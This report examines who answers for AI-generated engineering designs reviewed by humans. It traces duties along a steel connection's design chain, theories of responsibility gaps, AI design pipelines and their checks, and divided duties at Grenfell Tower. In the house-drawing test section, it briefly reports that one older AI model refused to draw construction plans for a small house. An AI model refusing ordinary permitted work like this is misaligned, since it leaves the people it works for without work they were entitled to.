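# Accountability for AI-Generated Engineering Designs Under Human Review

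## Who does what in an engineering design chain, and what accountability means

An engineering design is the set of drawings, calculations and digital models from which other people build something. Several firms usually contribute to the design of a building or bridge. In the United States, a licensed engineer, called the engineer of record, then seals the design with a stamp and signature, accepting professional responsibility for it. AI systems now produce drawings, calculations and whole concept designs, which people review, seal, approve and fabricate from. Accountability for these designs is about who must answer when one is wrong, to whom, and with what consequences. Long before AI, investigators of structural failures repeatedly found that each party thought another was responsible for the flaw.

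### The route of one beam connection

At one joint in an ordinary four-storey office building, a plate and a few bolts carry the load from a steel floor beam to a column. About a dozen parties handle this joint, or the information behind it, before anyone stands on the floor.

| Party | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Client (owner) | Advice on cost and feasibility | The brief: what the building is for, its size and budget |
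| Architect | The brief | The layout: column positions, spans, floor heights |
| Specialist consultant (ground, wind, machinery) | The layout | Soil strengths, weights and forces |
| Engineer of record | The layout and the consultants' figures | Sealed structural drawings and specifications |
| Independent checker, where there is one | The structural design and its assumptions | Comments or a certificate |
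| Building authority | The construction documents | A permit, and later approval to occupy |
| General contractor | The design documents | Their release to the fabricator |
| Fabricator | The released documents | Shop drawings for review, then finished steel |
| Connection engineer, working for the fabricator | Forces and design rules | Connection calculations |
| Detailer | Drawings and connection designs | Shop drawings, which show how to make each piece |
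| Inspector | Approved drawings and the steel itself | Inspection reports |
| Erector | Erection drawings and finished steel | The standing frame |

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), a trade body, describes the steel part of this route in its *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2022). The Code records the customs of the US steel trade and applies unless a contract provides otherwise.

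The architect's layout sets the beam's span, and the consultants' figures set part of its load. The engineer of record uses these to calculate the force that the beam end delivers to the column, then decides who will design the connection. AISC's *Requirements for Connections* (2025), a training sheet on the relevant clause, gives three options. The engineer of record can draw the connection completely, let an experienced detailer select or complete it from approved tables and details, or hand it to a licensed engineer working for the fabricator. According to *The Devil Is in the Details*, by the engineering firm GMS, the third option has long been common in the eastern United States, while engineers tend to keep the design themselves when they want more control, for instance over how a connection behaves in an earthquake.

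When the engineer of record has another firm finish the design of a joint, they must send that firm the loads, any restrictions on the type of connection, a sketch of the intended arrangement, and a statement of whether the loads are "service" or "factored". Suppose the beam end carries 100 kilonewtons of permanent weight and 150 of people and furniture. The service load is the sum, 250. The usual US strength method multiplies the two parts by 1.2 and 1.6 for safety, which gives a factored load of 360. A connection engineer who mistakes the 250 for a factored load will design for a load about 30 per cent too low, even though every line of the calculation is correct.

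Transfer forces are another source of error. If a diagonal brace meets the column at the same joint, some force has to pass through the connection from member to member. The connection engineer can derive this transfer force from member forces that act at the same moment, but not from a list of each member's worst case, because the worst cases may come from different storms or loading patterns. If the engineer of record provides only such a list, they also have to state the transfer force explicitly.

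The fabricator then sends the shop drawings and connection calculations to the general contractor and to what AISC calls the owner's designated representative for design, usually the engineer of record. The drawings are due back within 14 days unless the contract allows longer. Approval confirms that the fabricator read the contract documents correctly and that the design side has reviewed the connection details, and it releases the steel for fabrication. The fabricator is still responsible for detailed dimensions and for the fit of the parts. AISC says the drawings and calculations go to the design side because only that side has all the information needed to judge how a connection affects the whole frame. It also says the design side has kept responsibility for the safety of the entire structure since at least the 1927 edition.

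A second engineer's involvement can be falsely reassuring. The fabricator's engineer may rely on the forces supplied and is, in AISC's words, "not providing a peer review of the contract documents". If the engineer of record sent the wrong force, nobody at the fabricator has a duty to find the error. An independent checker might find it, but many ordinary buildings don't have one.

Inspection comes later still. The International Building Code, the model code behind most US building law, requires special inspection in the fabricator's shop unless the fabricator has approval to work without it. F&R's *The Steel Fabrication Shop and Special Inspections Conundrum* (2026) notes that only the building official can give that approval. The inspectors often work for the owner. Under a draft policy from HCAI (2024), California's hospital building authority, the owner would employ the agencies that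 inspect and test the steel. Inspectors compare the steel with the approved drawings. BTW Media's account of the 1981 Hyatt Regency walkway collapse in Kansas City observes that inspection based on an incomplete design record can repeat an earlier assumption instead of correcting it.

### Four meanings of "accountable"

Suppose the plate tears and the floor drops. People will ask who was responsible, and at least four different bodies may reply.

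An investigator, often a government agency or a panel of engineers, looks for the cause of a failure. The investigator applies a scientific standard, choosing the explanation that best fits the wreckage, the drawings and the tests, and does not punish anyone. BTW Media stresses that the federal reports on the Hyatt collapse could establish load paths and capacities but left professional discipline and liability to licensing bodies and courts, which used different records and standards.

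The licensing board handles professional discipline. It decides whether an engineer met the duties of the licence, and it can reprimand the engineer or suspend or revoke the licence even if no one was hurt. Some US states require the board to show that misconduct was more likely than not, while others require stricter "clear and convincing" proof.

In a civil case, a judge, jury or arbitrator decides who pays. They consider whether a party more likely than not broke its contract or fell below the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence legally expected of a reasonably competent professional in the same position. Trade custom is evidence of that standard but does not settle it, and AISC states that its Code is not intended to define a professional standard of care for the designer. Many civil claims end in a settlement, in which the parties need not admit anything.

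To establish criminal liability, prosecutors must prove a specific offence against a particular person or company beyond reasonable doubt. For a fatal design error, that generally means proving recklessness or gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake.

So four different answers about the torn plate could all be sound. The investigator finds that a transfer force was missing from the drawings. The board disciplines the engineer of record, who approved the connection without noticing the omission. The engineer's firm and the fabricator share a settlement, and prosecutors charge nobody because an oversight isn't a crime.

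Whether a driver or a company is considered responsible for an accident can depend a good deal on who is judging. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators described two software failures: the system had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's set-up had disabled software that might have braked automatically. The report also cited the driver's failure to brake in time.

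### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

All four bodies have trouble when there are many contributors. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought that the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort what responsibility means, and he preferred to keep looking for responsible individuals.

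In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) restates the criteria for responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson spends much of the argument rejecting excuses. "If I hadn't approved it, someone else would have" fails because it would excuse every reviewer. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither wilful nor negligent, and a manager need not have foreseen the particular error, only that errors of that kind were probable. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant. A reviewer with too many shop drawings and 14 days to check them can still ask for more time, even though asking is awkward and expensive.

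Thompson concedes that even after the method has given everyone a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson therefore proposes appointing people in advance to oversee how the organisation works, and holding them responsible for that oversight. They should be independent and knowledgeable, but it is hard to be both because the best knowledge comes from insiders. Thompson also criticises inquiries that name no one. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 said its aim was not "to assign individual blame", and Thompson thinks this made its report a less useful guide for later decision makers.

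The problem of many hands is that too many people could be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist and philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry, that nobody may be responsible. He holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as its operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This division breaks down for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a lift system that adjusts itself to traffic in a tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator chose it. A responsibility gap exists when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for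 it.

Matthias considers having an expert check a machine's output in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He argues that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. In engineering design, the law already requires an expert, who can review a drawing before anyone acts on it, whereas a lift acts before anyone can object. This seems to make a true gap much less likely for a building than for Matthias's examples. His argument still has some force as an economic point, though. If checking a machine's design properly costs as much as producing it, firms will be tempted to check less, and Matthias counts supervision that is impossible "for economic reasons" among the sources of the gap.

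Philosophers have since disagreed about whether the gap exists. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts them into fatalists, who think nothing can close it, deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty, and a group in between with constructive proposals. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage because an AI system can bear no responsibility, so all of it stays with designers, deployers and operators. This argument is too quick, because Matthias worried that the humans might not meet the conditions for responsibility either, and that worry doesn't depend on the machine bearing any.

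Maximilian Kiener gives a more serious reply in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of the driver's. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and walk away. The driver owes the family an explanation, having caused a harm that all drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener holds that a person is answerable, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against it. Most people who build, test, sell or use an AI system will meet both conditions, and each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved. The result is many responsible people where others see a gap. This creates a practical dilemma, because nobody can call them all to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

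This reply is persuasive for engineering, up to a point. Codes, contracts and licences already specify who must guard against what, so it would be hard to find a collapsed building for which no one owed an explanation. But a licensing board or a criminal court can do little if it establishes only answerability, not fault, since both generally need to find that someone did something wrong. Kiener accepts that blame is a separate matter, to be left open until those answerable have given their explanations. There could therefore still be a gap in blame, and the dilemma of whom to hold responsible looks very much like Thompson's problem of many hands.

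In practice people do hold someone responsible, but often the wrong person. Elish calls this person's position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, a human with limited control protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the operators lacked "sufficient information or authority" to fix the problem. Similarly, software controls most of a modern flight, but US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for all of it.

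Elish draws on a few selected accidents and studies public blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which overdosed patients in the 1980s. In that case, blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already been carried out. An engineer reviewing a design is rarely under as much pressure as a control-room operator during an accident. But an engineer who must approve hundreds of connections in two weeks, without being given the loads on them, is not much better placed than those operators.

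### A test for assigning responsibility

These texts suggest a test that none of them states in quite this form. The later sections apply it at each link of the chain. An assignment of responsibility is sound if the person:

1. had the information on which the decision depended;
2. had the competence and the time to judge it;
3. had the authority to refuse.

The first condition restates Matthias's requirement that a person know the facts, and Thompson's excuse of ignorance. The second draws on Thompson's call for knowledgeable overseers and on Matthias's cases in which a machine is too fast or too complex for anyone to supervise. The third covers both compulsion and the lack of authority that Elish found at Three Mile Island. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position on software: accountability must rest with at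 least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome.

Thompson's warning about negligence applies to all three conditions. An engineer who could have asked for the missing loads, or for another week, and did not, cannot use the lack of them as an excuse afterwards. The test determines whether the person named could have stopped the error, but it is not a legal standard. A court may well hold someone liable who fails it, and US licensing rules separately require responsible charge, which means that the engineer who seals work must have directed and controlled it.

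For the beam connection, the conditions give different results for different parties. The detailer can answer for the position of a bolt hole but cannot see the loads on the whole frame, so blaming the detailer for a wrong force would fail the first condition. The connection engineer answers for whether the plate can withstand the forces supplied, but not for the forces themselves. The building official can refuse a permit, which satisfies the third condition, but may have had neither the calculations for this joint nor the time to read them. The engineer of record has the information about the whole structure and the final say over the connection design, but may not meet the second condition, mainly for lack of time.

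## What AI systems now design and which decisions they take

An engineer can answer for a design only if they know what it assumes. When a junior colleague has done the calculations, the engineer can ask which loads they used and why. An AI design pipeline is a sequence of AI models and conventional engineering software that turns a brief into drawings, calculations or a model. It makes the same kinds of choices as the junior colleague, often without anyone asking about them. These pipelines became much more capable during 2026. One of the most complete published examples designed a foundation for an offshore wind turbine.

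### From written requirements to a floating foundation

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, describe a system named the AI Engineer, which a team based mainly at Zhejiang University in China developed. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, decides which program to run next and how to react to the result. Conventional engineering software does the physics. The team used the system to design a floating steel platform for a 20-megawatt (MW) turbine, in these steps:

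1. The LLM converts written requirements into a structured specification. The requirements cover the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the rules of the certifying body.
2. The system loads an existing platform as a starting point, such as the published research design OC4, and marks the regions that it may reshape.
3. A topology optimisation searches for the stiffest layout that a fixed amount of material allows. It divides the region into small elements, removes those that carry little load and puts material back where stress is high.
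4. The system enlarges the layout for the bigger turbine. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by a factor that starts at the square root of the power ratio. OC4 carries a 5 MW turbine, so the factor would start at √(20/5) = 2. The system then adjusts it to use the least steel per megawatt without letting the platform tilt more than 5 degrees under the turbine's maximum rated thrust.
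5. A sizing optimisation varies the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes over 100 rounds to reduce weight, within limits on tilt, strength, fatigue and vibration. Simulations of wind, waves and structure together test the result.
6. The system produces drawings and a design report.
7. An automated reviewer scores the design. The search stops when the total reaches at least 85 out of 100 with no sub-score under 60.

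If a program crashes or a design breaks a limit, the system applies a predefined correction and repeats the step.

The finished design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, the human-designed baseline platform. This saves 8.1 per cent, or about 450 tonnes over the whole platform, and the estimated cost per kilowatt falls by the same percentage. The result is impressive because more than 200 researchers and engineers spent two years on TuQiang, but the AI team included TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation, who supplied the design information.

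The team then sent its highest-scoring design to the China Classification Society (CCS), one of the organisations that check ships and offshore structures against technical rules. The CCS panel asked three rounds of questions, first about the design rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The team responded with extra analyses and design revisions, using the system's audit trail to find the calculation behind each question. CCS then granted Approval in Principle to the revised design, which both the AI system and the human panel had helped shape.

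Approval in Principle confirms, at the concept or preliminary stage, that a concept meets the relevant rules and can go forward to detailed design. It doesn't cover the detailed design, fabrication, installation or final type approval. The AI Engineer doesn't yet produce weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans, and Yu and colleagues accept that any claim about surviving a typhoon needs full-scale testing. In the office building with the beam connection, the equivalent stage comes before anyone has chosen the bolts.

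### How far to trust the automated reviewer

Because CCS cannot examine thousands of candidates, the automated reviewer decides when one is good enough to end the search. It is a formula that scores a candidate on capacity (15 per cent of the total), steel per megawatt (30), unit cost (25), ease of construction (15) and fatigue life (15). It runs no simulations because the solvers have already tested the candidate.

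Yu and colleagues call the threshold of 85 "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", but their evidence is thin. They scored 11 real floating wind projects with the reviewer and again against published classification rules, and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 would mean that both methods put the projects in the same order. If the correlation comes from 11 pairs, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, or from weak to excellent agreement. The team also reports close agreement for 89 per cent of projects, which is impossible with 11 projects, since ten would be 91 per cent. Elsewhere the team writes of "more than 11" projects, so the sample behind each figure is unclear.

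A bigger weakness is that the same team produced the second set of scores. Those scores reflect how the team reads the rules, but the claim is about what regulators decide. The sample also seems to contain no designs that a regulator rejected, and without them nobody can tell whether a low score predicts rejection. The threshold corresponds to the 90th percentile of projects that had passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects scored below it. A design that scores 70 might be acceptable to a regulator but heavier or more expensive.

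The only direct test was the one design submitted to CCS, which had scored 91. It passed after revisions, but the team submitted no design with a middling score for comparison. Of the subjects the CCS panel raised, only fatigue clearly appears among the reviewer's five. The reviewer looks useful for ranking designs by economy once the solvers have checked them, but the case for the platform's safety rests on those solver runs and the CCS review.

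### Building frames and house drawings

Research on ordinary building structures supports continuing to use solvers to decide whether a design is accepted. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, tested a pipeline on 44 beams, trusses and frames. When the LLM agents produced each design in one pass, 56.8 per cent of the designs complied with the design code. Compliance rose to 98.6 per cent when a conventional solver and code checker sent each violation, such as a beam that sagged 21 per cent more than allowed, back for repair.

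In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a physics program decides whether to accept a building design. They tested replacing the program with an LLM judge that saw the brief, the code limits and the design parameters but no simulation results. Only about 21 per cent of the designs complied, but the judge accepted about 49 per cent, and 58 per cent of its acceptances were wrong. A stronger model did hardly any better.

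However, a physics check covers only what somebody put into it. In Jiang and colleagues' main trial with one LLM, 91 per cent of designs passed the system's own checks, but only 36 per cent also passed further tests against recorded earthquakes and wind and met a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. The beam rule caused much of the drop, because the program tried thicker columns before it tried a different layout, and thick columns shorten the clear span until the beams break the rule. When the researchers built the rule into the search, fewer designs passed the system's own checks, but the share that passed everything rose from 36 to 45 per cent.

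Producing a plausible model is also much easier than producing the right one. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI configurations on 50 standard structural tasks, three times each. With only generic instructions, the systems produced a model in 87 per cent of attempts, but the model matched the reference structure in 25 per cent, and 22 per cent of attempts succeeded from start to finish. Specialised engineering instructions and tighter validation raised the start-to-finish success rate to 82.9 per cent.

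AI-generated drawings have also improved quickly. In October 2026 the architect Stephen Gallagher tested 13 models on producing a full set of construction drawings for a small house (*AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher 2026). Each model received the same instructions, rough concept sketches of the house, and a drawing set for a different house as a reference. The models drew without using any existing drafting software.

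The oldest model, Claude Opus 3 from 2024, refused the task. Most models from 2025 and early 2026 produced simple, cartoonish drawings, and none released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant layout errors. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, correctly drew the roof, which has two different slopes. Its first draft still had mistakes at the roof's rakes (sloping edges) and eaves (horizontal edges), which it corrected after Gallagher marked them. Gallagher judged the final set good enough to obtain a building permit.

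Gallagher gave the worst models no feedback and some others a little. Opus 5.5 received the most, with written comments and two rounds of redlining, the marked-up corrections that senior architects give to junior staff. This is realistic, and Gallagher is open about it, but it means that the permit-quality set came from a model and an experienced architect working together. The test also covered only one simple house. The person who judged the drawings had conceived the building and knew exactly what it should look like, which a reviewer seeing a design for the first time would not.

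### How widely firms use AI

Professional surveys from 2026 suggest that most firms now use AI, but far fewer use it for technical design. The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) found that 74 per cent of practices use AI, up from 59 per cent in 2025 and 41 per cent in 2024. *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* (Croft and Benz, 2026) reports that, among practices using AI, 56 per cent use it for early visualisation, 40 per cent for checking compliance with standards and regulations, and 24 per cent for specifications or technical design. As a share of all practices, that is roughly 30 per cent for compliance checking and 18 per cent for specifications or technical design. Only 19 per cent of practices have a written AI policy.

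Sources differ on how often these practices use AI. Croft and Benz treat the 74 per cent as practices that use AI at least occasionally, whereas CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports that they use it "for most projects". The first reading fits better with the construction industry's figures. For *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) surveyed surveyors and other professionals worldwide. In construction, 39 per cent reported early pilots, 19 per cent regular use in specific processes, and about 4 per cent wider use. One respondent worried about newly qualified colleagues "blindly trusting it".

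American figures for AI use vary widely. A survey by the software company Bluebeam put use at 27 per cent (ASCE, 2025). *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026), by the training company Engineering Management Institute, found 88 per cent, although only 21 per cent used AI daily. Neither sample represents structural engineers as a whole. A survey of 628 executives at US engineering and design firms is more informative about investment. *Engineering Firms Report Rebounding Economic Confidence, Accelerating AI Investment* (Jain, 2026) reports from it that more than half of firms are investing in staff with AI skills.

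The form of the AI may matter more for accountability than the percentage. NCSEA's *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce and Teams*, which summarises research among US structural engineers, notes that firms commonly rely on AI features in software they already have. An engineer using a familiar program may not realise that a new feature has made a choice they used to make. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, lists the tasks that the profession most often discusses automating: load calculations, connection design checks and verification of code compliance. All of these involve choices that a finished drawing doesn't show.

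### Decisions that nobody notices

Hidden assumptions were a problem before AI. The Institution of Structural Engineers in Britain reviewed more than 900 confidential safety reports, 43 per cent of which involved digital processes (Lockhart, 2026, *Digital reflections*). Calculation errors made up 22 per cent of all reports and often came from engineers' inconsistent calculations and assumptions. A pipeline can repeat such an assumption across hundreds of structural members or every project that uses the pipeline.

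The LLM makes some decisions as it reads the brief. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which separate AI agents set out the geometry and assign the loads before any conventional software runs. The solver then calculates the effect of the loads it receives, and cannot detect that one in the brief is missing. Luo and colleagues had to guard against the LLM confusing a beam's span with its total length or getting the direction of a load wrong. Their pipeline draws the structure with its supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm it before solving.

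The choice of load cases, the combinations of loads that a structure must withstand, needs especially close scrutiny in an optimised design. An optimiser removes material until it reaches a limit, so if nobody included a certain storm direction or loading pattern, the structure may have little spare strength to cover the omission. A cautious human designer often leaves some spare strength unintentionally by rounding up a beam size.

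Default values fill in whatever the brief omits. Luo and colleagues' pipeline limits the sag of a simply supported beam to its span divided by 250, which allows 36 millimetres on a 9-metre beam. That much sag may be fine in a warehouse but too much above a glass partition. The code edition can also be a default, if the pipeline uses whichever edition somebody loaded. In the United States, the 2022 edition of the load standard ASCE 7 raised the mapped snow loads and cut the factor that multiplies them from 1.6 to 1.0. A pipeline that combined an old map value with the new factor would underestimate the design snow load by more than a third, although each number would look correct by itself.

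The AI Engineer makes simplifications, as all engineers must. It assumes a uniform wall thickness when it first enlarges the platform, and it uses a quick approximation instead of the full simulation during sizing. Both are reasonable if a fuller analysis follows. Its treatment of failed calculations needs more care. When a solver cannot reach a stable answer, one correction the system is permitted to make is to relax the tolerance, which means accepting a less exact solution. The cause of the failure is often purely numerical, but sometimes the structure itself is unstable, and an experienced analyst would want to know which is the case.

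The discarded options are probably the hardest to see. The AI Engineer found several designs that met all the structural limits, but the team submitted only the highest-scoring one. Under the scoring weights, a design can lose 15 points on fatigue life, gain 10 on steel and still score higher overall. An owner who expects difficult offshore repairs might prefer the heavier platform, but would need to know it was an option.

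A person could find each of these decisions, usually somewhere other than the final drawings:

| Decision | Where a person could see it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the brief | A preview of the model, before analysis | The brief and the architect's layout |
| Load cases | The load tables in the calculation report | A list the engineer made independently |
| Default values | The solver's input file, with unspecified values marked | The needs of this building and its site |
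| Code edition | The list of codes, with years | The edition that applies to the permit |
| Simplifications | The description of the analysis model | A hand calculation or a fuller model |
| Relaxed tolerances | The solver log | A rerun at the original setting |
| Checks left out | The list of checks that ran | The code's own requirements |
| Discarded options | The ranked candidates and scoring weights | The client's priorities |

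The AI Engineer lets experts inspect and adjust the work between phases but does not require it. Yu and colleagues still hold that the human engineer who submits the design is ultimately accountable for it. That is fair only if the engineer had access to the information in the table and time to use it. People outside the project also make some of the choices. Yu and colleagues spent about three person-months setting up the tools and calibrating the reviewer. In a commercial product, the people doing this work would set the defaults for every later building, though they may never see the brief for any of them.

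## How design duties are divided among firms, and how they fell between them at Grenfell Tower

The people who set a design tool's defaults often work for a different firm from the engineer who relies on them, and their contracts determine what each owes the other. Dividing duties among firms also causes difficulty on conventional projects. In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread quickly mainly because a recent refurbishment had added aluminium panels with a polyethylene core to the outside. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) shows that several firms had accepted a duty to ensure the new wall complied with the fire rules, but that each thought somebody else was dealing with it.

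### How contracts divide a design

A client usually appoints each consultant under a contract whose schedule of services lists the tasks the fee covers. One firm, often the architect, acts as lead designer and coordinates the others, while specialists design parts such as the cladding. Each firm promises to use reasonable skill and care on the tasks in its own schedule. If a task is missing from every schedule, no firm is responsible for it, even if they would all agree that the building needs it.

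Under a design-and-build contract, the client hands the design to the contractor part-way through. The contractor is then responsible to the client for the whole design, often including what the client's own consultants have already drawn, and passes parts of the design to subcontractors. The architect may start working for the contractor through novation, a replacement contract that makes the contractor the architect's new client. If another consultant, such as the fire engineer, is not novated, that consultant may stop work while everyone else assumes they are still working.

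Overlapping duties can be as dangerous as missing ones. If three firms' contracts each require compliance with the building regulations, each firm may expect the other two to be checking.

The regulation that mattered most at Grenfell required the external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position. Official guidance gave designers two main ways to show that the walls complied. They could choose components that each met a stated standard, which for insulation on a building over 18 metres was "limited combustibility", or rely on a full-scale fire test of the whole wall system. Most witnesses who gave evidence about the design either thought the project had taken the first route or did not know which it had taken.

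| Party | What it was engaged to do | What it believed | What the Inquiry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio E, architect | Lead the design, choose materials and coordinate the other designers | Specialists answered for their own work, and building control would confirm compliance | It never established whether the panels and insulation were suitable, and fell seriously below the standard of a competent architect |
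| Rydon, main contractor | Take responsibility for the whole design and build it | Others had settled the safety of the design before it arrived, and building control would catch any defects | It failed to coordinate the design or appoint a fire engineer |
| Harley, cladding subcontractor | Design and install the cladding in line with the regulations | Studio E had checked everything in the specification | It did not investigate the materials, and bears a significant degree of responsibility for the fire |
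| Exova, fire engineer | Write the fire safety strategy | Studio E would send details of the cladding, and its own appointment ended when Rydon arrived | It never finished the strategy or warned anyone that it was incomplete |
| Building control, at the local council | Decide whether the plans and the finished work complied | The experienced professionals on the project had checked the materials | It approved plans that lacked details of the panels and insulation, and later certified a wall that did not comply |

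### The analysis that Exova promised

Exova issued its outline fire strategy three times, in October 2012, October 2013 and November 2013. None mentioned that the project included cladding the tower. All three used the same sentence to say that the changes would have no adverse effect on external fire spread, but that this "will be confirmed by an analysis in a future issue". Exova had not yet analysed anything, and its consultant had no details of the wall. The Inquiry concluded that Exova had no basis for even a provisional opinion.

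The consultant expected Studio E to send the details, while Studio E's project architect expected the consultant to ask for them. The architect also took the sentence to mean that Exova had no immediate concerns. Exova used peer review, but the colleague who reviewed the second version was junior to the author and did not know about the cladding. He trusted the author to add the analysis later and did not know that the author had never advised on cladding a high-rise block of flats.

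Rydon took over in 2014, and the unfinished third version of the strategy became part of its contract. Artelia, the client's agent, was supposed to monitor Rydon. Its representative had noticed that the strategy needed more work and assumed that Rydon would arrange it, yet Artelia's minutes of April 2014 record the strategy as complete. Rydon said at several meetings that it would appoint Exova. A Rydon manager later told Studio E by email that if Studio E was getting "some free advice then great". By November the item had disappeared from the minutes, and nobody had recorded a decision.

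Exova kept giving advice, but no fire engineer ever considered whether the cladding was safe. Between April 2014 and March 2016, Exova's consultant was sent or copied into at least 40 emails. In September 2014 Studio E asked him about cavity barriers, which stop fire travelling through the gap behind the cladding, and attached a datasheet for the insulation. He answered without opening the datasheet. He later told the Inquiry that if he had known the project would use this insulation, he would have called it unacceptable without test evidence. He also said he had not asked for full details of the wall because he did not want to do hours of unpaid work.

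Studio E's architect said that in these exchanges Exova had told him emphatically that the insulation was appropriate, which the consultant denied. The Inquiry preferred the consultant's account, partly because nobody had mentioned such an assurance in writing at the time.

Building, a trade magazine, quotes the panel's conclusion that Exova's failure to identify the risks was "positively dangerous". The panel accepted that others had briefed Exova badly. But Exova's presence on the project gave the design team and the client a false sense of security, and building control also relied on Exova's presence. In this respect, an unfinished strategy may have been worse than none, because a missing document would have been easier to notice.

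### Why three overlapping duties did not help

Studio E argued that Harley, as the specialist, had taken responsibility for the whole cladding design. Harley's terms partly support this, because they made it responsible for ensuring that the façade complied. But Studio E had also agreed to seek to ensure that all designs met the regulations, and the Inquiry held that this duty continued after the move to Rydon. Studio E nevertheless checked Harley's drawings only for "architectural intent", meaning whether they matched the preliminary design. According to Building Design's *Grenfell Inquiry report*, Studio E went into liquidation in 2020, four years before the Inquiry panel published its findings.

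The paperwork made these misunderstandings more likely. Studio E and Rydon exchanged proposals for a contract in April 2014 but did not complete the deed until February 2016, when the refurbishment was nearly finished. Harley worked throughout under a letter of intent with many appendices and incorporated terms, some of which it had not read. Responsibility was just as unclear within Harley. One director assumed that the design manager had checked the materials in the specification, but the design manager said he had never considered the question.

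In January 2013 the contractor Leadbitter warned Studio E against putting combustible insulation behind the cladding. The client's project manager asked Rydon about the cladding's fire performance in November 2014 and again in April 2015, and the Inquiry found no evidence that Rydon acted on either request.

None of the main participants was well placed to judge the wall, because each lacked some of the information, competence, time or authority needed to do so. Studio E chose the materials but did not understand the fire guidance. Rydon could have stopped the work, but its staff on the project had no substantive knowledge of the regulations. Exova's consultant lacked the drawings when he wrote the fire safety strategy and had no formal training in fire engineering. The building control officer could have rejected the plans, but he had perhaps 120 to 130 projects to oversee, and this was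 his first high-rise residential recladding.

Each party could have asked for the information it lacked. The Inquiry called missing information "a poor excuse" for Exova, whose job included obtaining it, but also recognised that the industry was confused about fire classifications. In its statement on publication, *The Inquiry publishes Phase 2 report*, the panel also held the government, the manufacturers and the bodies that certified the materials responsible, and blamed some of the failures on dishonesty and greed. The Metropolitan Police were conducting a separate criminal investigation.

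The Inquiry thought Rydon could and should have used a responsibility matrix, a table showing which firm is responsible for each part of the work. A crude matrix might have changed little, because Studio E, Rydon and Harley could all have put their names beside "external wall compliance" and carried on as before. The matrix could have exposed the problem only if it had divided that item into tasks and assigned each task to one named party.

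### Dutyholders under the Building Safety Act

Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022. Building regulations that took effect in England in October 2023 then gave legal duties to five kinds of "dutyholder", on ordinary building work as well as on towers:

- **The client** must arrange for the project to have enough time and resources to comply. If more than one contractor will work on it, the client must also appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor.
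- **The principal designer** must be a designer with control over the design work. This person or firm plans, manages, monitors and coordinates that work, and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to the design would comply.
- **Every designer** has a similar duty for their own work. Anyone who designs only a part must also consider the design work directly related to it and report any concerns to the principal designer.
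- **The principal contractor** coordinates the building work so that it complies, and liaises with the principal designer.
- **Every contractor** must make sure that their own building work complies.

Individual designers and contractors need the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours that their work demands, and firms need the organisational capability. A principal designer must also be competent to manage the whole design for compliance. A firm acting as principal designer must name a competent individual to manage the role. Nobody may accept an appointment for which they are not competent, and whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check their competence. This includes the client, who needs no technical qualification.

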